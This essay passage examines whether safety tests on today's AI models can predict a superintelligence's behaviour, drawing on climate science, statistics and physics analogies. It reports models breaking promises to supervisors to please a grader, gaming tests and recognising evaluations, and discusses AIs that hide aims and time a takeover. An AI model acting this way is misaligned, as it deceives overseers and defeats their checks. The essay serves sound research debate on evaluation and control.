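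That reply matters for AI because pessimists use a similar argument. S.K., for instance, writes that no one knows of a goal that developers could give a superintelligence without disastrous results. The failure to find one is some evidence that safe goals are hard to find, but how strong that evidence is depends on how thoroughly people have searched. When physicists made similar arguments for the Higgs particle, they could support them by pointing to earlier particles that their theories had correctly predicted. Researchers who study superintelligence have no comparable successes, whichever side they are on.

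### Ruling out what is impossible

Climate scientists also have to advise governments before their long-range forecasts can be tested. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a way to do this in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009). Different climate models can fit the same past data, so he concludes that a simulation shows only what might happen. Scientists then have to decide which possible futures to put before governments.

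According to Betz, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes a future only if scientists have positive grounds for thinking it possible, such as a model run that produces it. He calls this rule modal verificationism, where "modal" means "concerning what is possible". His alternative, modal falsificationism, is to include every future scientists can describe until someone shows that it conflicts with what is known.

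A list restricted to model results would have left out the ozone hole. In the early 1980s, models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds and predicted a slow thinning of the ozone layer. In 1985 scientists reported a huge seasonal loss over Antarctica that no model had produced. *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*, also by Betz, suggests that complex climate models may be most useful for foreseeing the next such surprise.

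Scientists can rule out some futures without knowing how likely the others are. Melting all the ice on land would raise the sea by more than 60 meters. In 2008 the glaciologist Tad Pfeffer and two colleagues calculated how fast glaciers would have to flow to raise it by more than two meters by 2100, and concluded that this was physically untenable. But this limit is only as reliable as its assumptions about ice, and later researchers proposed ways that ice cliffs might collapse faster than assumed.

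The method also applies to the first seconds of superintelligence, where physical limits such as the speed of light already rule out some possibilities. But the remaining possibilities include both a quick disaster and almost nothing happening, and a government that prepared equally for all of them could not set priorities.

*Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (2023) criticizes the view that climate models show only what is possible, and notes that climate scientists regularly use groups of models to produce probability distributions. Forecasters of superintelligence cannot easily do the same, because they have no set of models that anyone has checked against a past transition.

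Betz later decided that scientists do not have to choose between his two rules. He now thinks policymakers should hear which possibilities have been verified, which have been ruled out, and which have merely been described. We can sort claims about AI in the same way. An AI that finds security holes in widely used software is a verified possibility, because AIs have already done so. An AI that signals faster than light is ruled out, as far as anyone knows. An AI that designs working nanotechnology in its first minute, without an experiment, is merely described, because nobody has shown that this is possible or impossible.

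## What can tests on today's AI show about a superintelligence?

Developers test new AI models for deception, sabotage and other dangerous behavior before releasing them. If we could infer from the results how a superintelligence would behave, we would know a good deal about its first seconds in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can't learn enough from such tests, because of the one-try claim.

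*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can learn from failures only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. But their methods have to work once the AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, when one failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Suppose you are considering making your coworker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator in your town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behavior there is poor evidence of what he would do if he had an army.

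Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for fake weapons differs from one that can find real ones. Developers could also study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real chance. That prediction would rely on a theory of how its mind works that nobody has tested in that situation, and its mind may change a lot as it becomes superintelligent or builds successors.

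### One try, or many small ones?

Barnett and colleagues, who also call this theory unfalsifiable, doubt that there is a sharp line between before and after. They predict a middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and people could find and fix their faults. They say OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and corrected them. Yudkowsky and Soares have compared AIs to dragons, which will roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

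Two reviewers of the book raise the same objection. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that people will get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Kraus suggests in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a jump like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and calls such a jump far from certain.

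Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends him with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would know a lot from earlier spacecraft, but a miss would still kill everyone.

I think the asteroid reply is correct, but it supports only part of the one-try claim as people usually understand it. A failure that kills everyone allows no second attempt, however gradually AI improves. Earlier tests can still be informative, though. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, but many work anyway because tests on Earth reveal most of what matters.

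Gradual progress may also require developers to succeed many times. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, compares the situation to a repeated game that people can lose only once. Suppose developers build ten AIs in turn, each able to take over and each with an independent 95 percent chance of being safe. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If developers learn enough to halve the risk with each new AI, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

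Barak expects any disaster to follow a series of smaller failures. In his version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, then becomes a manager, a mayor, the governor of a province and finally the leader of the country. Barak finds it very unlikely that Bob would hide his intentions perfectly at every stage while making mistakes at everything else. He thinks that if people failed, they would have had many chances and missed them all.

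Others in the discussion reply that an AI may have good reason to wait. In one commenter's example, an AI's chance of taking over rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and it acts only when it thinks the chance has reached 23 percent. Its behavior therefore changes suddenly on day 23, even though its ability has grown gradually. If developers can make it overestimate its chances by five points, it will act on day 18 instead. They would then face an 18 percent risk of a takeover, and would learn what the AI wants if the attempt failed. Another commenter describes a harder case, in which AIs learn to hide their aims reliably before they can take over. Researchers could then catch only the less capable ones, which may differ in important ways from those that hide well.

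Barak answers that the patient AI would have to care only about taking over, and that with many copies in use, some would probably give themselves away. His point about copies is weakened by the fact that copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same circumstances.

Both sides accept that a superintelligence will differ from today's models and that people can still learn something from today's. They disagree about whether the transition changes something that makes earlier tests uninformative. A new setting alone doesn't necessarily make them uninformative. As another commenter points out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Bob's case is different because real power changes what he can gain by behaving badly.

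We can quantify this with the formula for flawed arguments. Suppose tests show a 1 percent risk of disaster if nothing relevant changes, and suppose the risk would be 50 percent if something does.

| Chance of a relevant change | Overall risk | Overall risk if more tests cut the 1 percent to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 percent | 10.8 percent | 10 percent |
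| 80 percent | 40.2 percent | 40 percent |

People who think a relevant change is likely would therefore learn little from more tests of the same kind. They would learn more from evidence about the change itself.

### What do 10,000 clean tests prove?

Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests without a failure. If it fails a fraction *p* of the time and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean record is

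(1 − *p*)^10,000

The chance of a clean record is 5 percent when *p*, the true failure rate, is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. If the rate were higher, a clean record would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 0.03 percent. For any large number of clean tests *n*, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

A failure rate of 0.03 percent would still produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

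The limit applies only to the same model under the same conditions. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. If users give the model different tasks, or developers train it further, the true rate could be 10 percent even if the calculation was correct.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, built to predict sepsis. The tool seemed highly accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That helps predict who has sepsis, but it is of little use to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

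Test results are a better guide to behavior outside the test when people know why the product passed. *Nobody knows how to reliably test for AI safety* gives the example of car crash tests, which engineers trust partly because they designed the frame to absorb the impact and know it will do the same on a public road. The post argues that nobody has a comparable explanation for a language model's good behavior, so passing a test gives no reason at all to expect safety elsewhere. That conclusion is too strong, because many AI products do work outside the tests, but an explanation would justify far more confidence than another 10,000 clean results.

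### Honest until midnight

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about why we expect the future to be like the past. He chose a future date and called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after the date will be blue.

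The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a similar argument about AI in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He compares two rules that a model might have learned: to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. Until that moment, everything the model does fits both rules. That date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. Arvan concludes that neither tests nor studies of a model's internal workings can ever show that it is safe. He thinks people can control AIs only as they control one another, with police, armies and social incentives.

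Arvan's argument would also rule out generalizations we have good reason to trust. All our evidence about gravity also fits the rule that gravity will stop next year, and all our evidence about punishment fits the rule that punishment will stop deterring people next year. If we can never trust a generalization that has such rivals, we can't trust Arvan's own remedy either.

*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* argues that we can safely assume nature follows simple rules, but can't assume the same of a learning algorithm, which can have complicated effects that nobody intended. Such effects are possible, but training doesn't choose at random among all the rules that fit the data. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and a model that planned to start lying on a certain date would need a way to track the date, which ordinary training does nothing to favor.

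However, a simple rule isn't necessarily safe. "Say whatever earns approval" is about as simple as "tell the truth", and it fits almost any test in which people approve of the truth. An AI could also have a reason to change its behavior when it gains power, whereas an emerald has no reason to turn blue. A few simple rules that training might produce are therefore much more worrying than the infinite number of strange ones. Researchers can look for these simple rules by designing tests in which they lead to different behavior.

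### Standing in for a black hole

Physicists have sometimes supported claims about things they can't observe with experiments on something else. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off faint radiation. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, while the background radiation in space is at 2.7 degrees, so astronomers can't expect to detect the black hole's radiation.

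In 1981 the physicist William Unruh found that sound in a moving fluid obeys the same equations as light near a black hole. Where the fluid flows faster than sound, sound can't travel upstream, much as light can't escape a black hole. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing the sound version of Hawking radiation in a cloud of extremely cold atoms.

The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such an experiment can support Hawking's claim about real black holes. The same equations have to describe both the fluid and the black hole, and physicists need independent grounds for thinking that they do, despite the two systems' different ingredients. Physicists have theoretical arguments that Hawking's result hardly depends on the smallest scales, where a fluid and a black hole differ most. Critics answer that the argument is circular because it assumes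 that black holes obey the equations, which is the point in doubt.

Today's models resemble a future superintelligence in some respects, especially if developers build it with similar methods, so tests on them give some support to claims about how training shapes a neural network. But Fermi had equations that held for both his small test piles and the full-size reactor, and AI researchers have no equivalent. Claims about what an AI would do with a real chance to take over the world have the weakest support, because no present-day model has that chance.

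Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even excellent equations can fail outside the range where people have tested them. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making one interstellar delivery, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics could cite a huge number of successful predictions and would still fail, because Newton's theory is wrong near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit.

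The example also shows why intermediate tests matter. Newton's formula for momentum is too low by about 0.005 percent at 1 percent of the speed of light, 0.5 percent at a tenth of that speed, and 13 percent at half of it. Engineers who sent progressively faster probes would see the error grow long before it ruined a delivery. The aliens' bargain is so dangerous because it doesn't allow such probes. Barak thinks AI development does allow similar tests, while his critics think an AI could hide the growing error.

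### Forecasts that researchers could check

Researchers can also measure how well results carry over in cases where they can find out the answer. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it used smaller models to predict how well the finished one would do. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and OpenAI fitted the formula

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used for training, *b* is negative and *c* is the part of the loss that more computing can't remove. According to the company's 2023 technical report, models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power gave an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a set of computer code. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well from models trained with at most a thousandth as much.

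Some abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, after luck had made a good bet lose or a bad bet win. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well. Someone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues showed that many apparent jumps in AI models' abilities came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. A model that gets each part right half the time will almost never succeed. At 80 percent per part it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Testers who measured the separate parts would see steady progress. The same may be true of dangerous abilities that need many steps,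 so measuring the steps can give an earlier warning if testers know which steps to measure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that gets a harmless answer nearly every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the elicitation probability, and much of the danger comes from the few questions where it is highest.

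Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities grow regularly with the number of questions. Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically has a 10^−6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so to extrapolate, we divide it by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase in questions.

| Number of questions | Typical chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
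| --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

In this example, a developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see nothing wrong. The forecast would still indicate that some questions asked in wider use could get a harmful answer quite often.

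To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast the worst question in much larger ones, mostly by measuring the chance of one specific harmful reply. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

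Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for chatbots in jobs such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

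These results are good evidence that people can forecast rare failures across a thousandfold increase in use, the largest increase tested. But the model stayed the same, and the test questions came from the same source as the later ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that the forecasting method requires knowing what users will ask, and offers a way to estimate the risk from any single question. This second method steers a copy of the model toward harmful answers so that they become common enough to count, then corrects for how much the steering raised their frequency. Researchers can then study rare answers with fewer samples, but they still have to think of the questions to test.

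### How training changes a model

A model's goals can also change between stages of training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that learned either goal will behave the same way, so this is a realistic version of Goodman's puzzle.

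In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other copy on documents that said the opposite. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

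| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed that the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Anyone who had tested only the early version would have badly underestimated how strongly the late version sided with the grader. But 14 other coding tests showed that this tendency generally grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader.

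This gives a little support to each side of the debate over the one-try claim. Researchers could see an unwanted tendency growing in a model far too weak to take over, as Barak would expect. But they needed an unusual experiment to find it, and more training made it stronger, so finding no such tendency in an early model would have been misleading. All the versions came from a single training run, and the results don't describe the finished o3, which also had safety training.

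Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework to explain why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because training can reward a general strategy on every task. If a model practices one task 1,000 times, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded as often as a general strategy. If it practices 100 tasks ten times each, training can reward each such trick at most ten times, but it can still reward the general strategy 1,000 times. Developers can test this prediction on today's models by varying the mix of tasks.

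Models can also behave well in situations their training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice oneself. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits of their behavior.

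According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), models increasingly recognize when people are testing them. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

In the discussion of Barak's post, one commenter wants developers to get failures close to zero on tasks that models can already do safely, such as working on a program without deleting it, before building anything more capable. Another warns against making zero the target, because a falling failure rate will look like progress whether developers have fixed the cause or only taught the model to pass the tests. The separate audits in Anthropic's experiment are one way to tell the difference, because the training did not target them. Such audits can cover only situations that developers know how to set up with current models.
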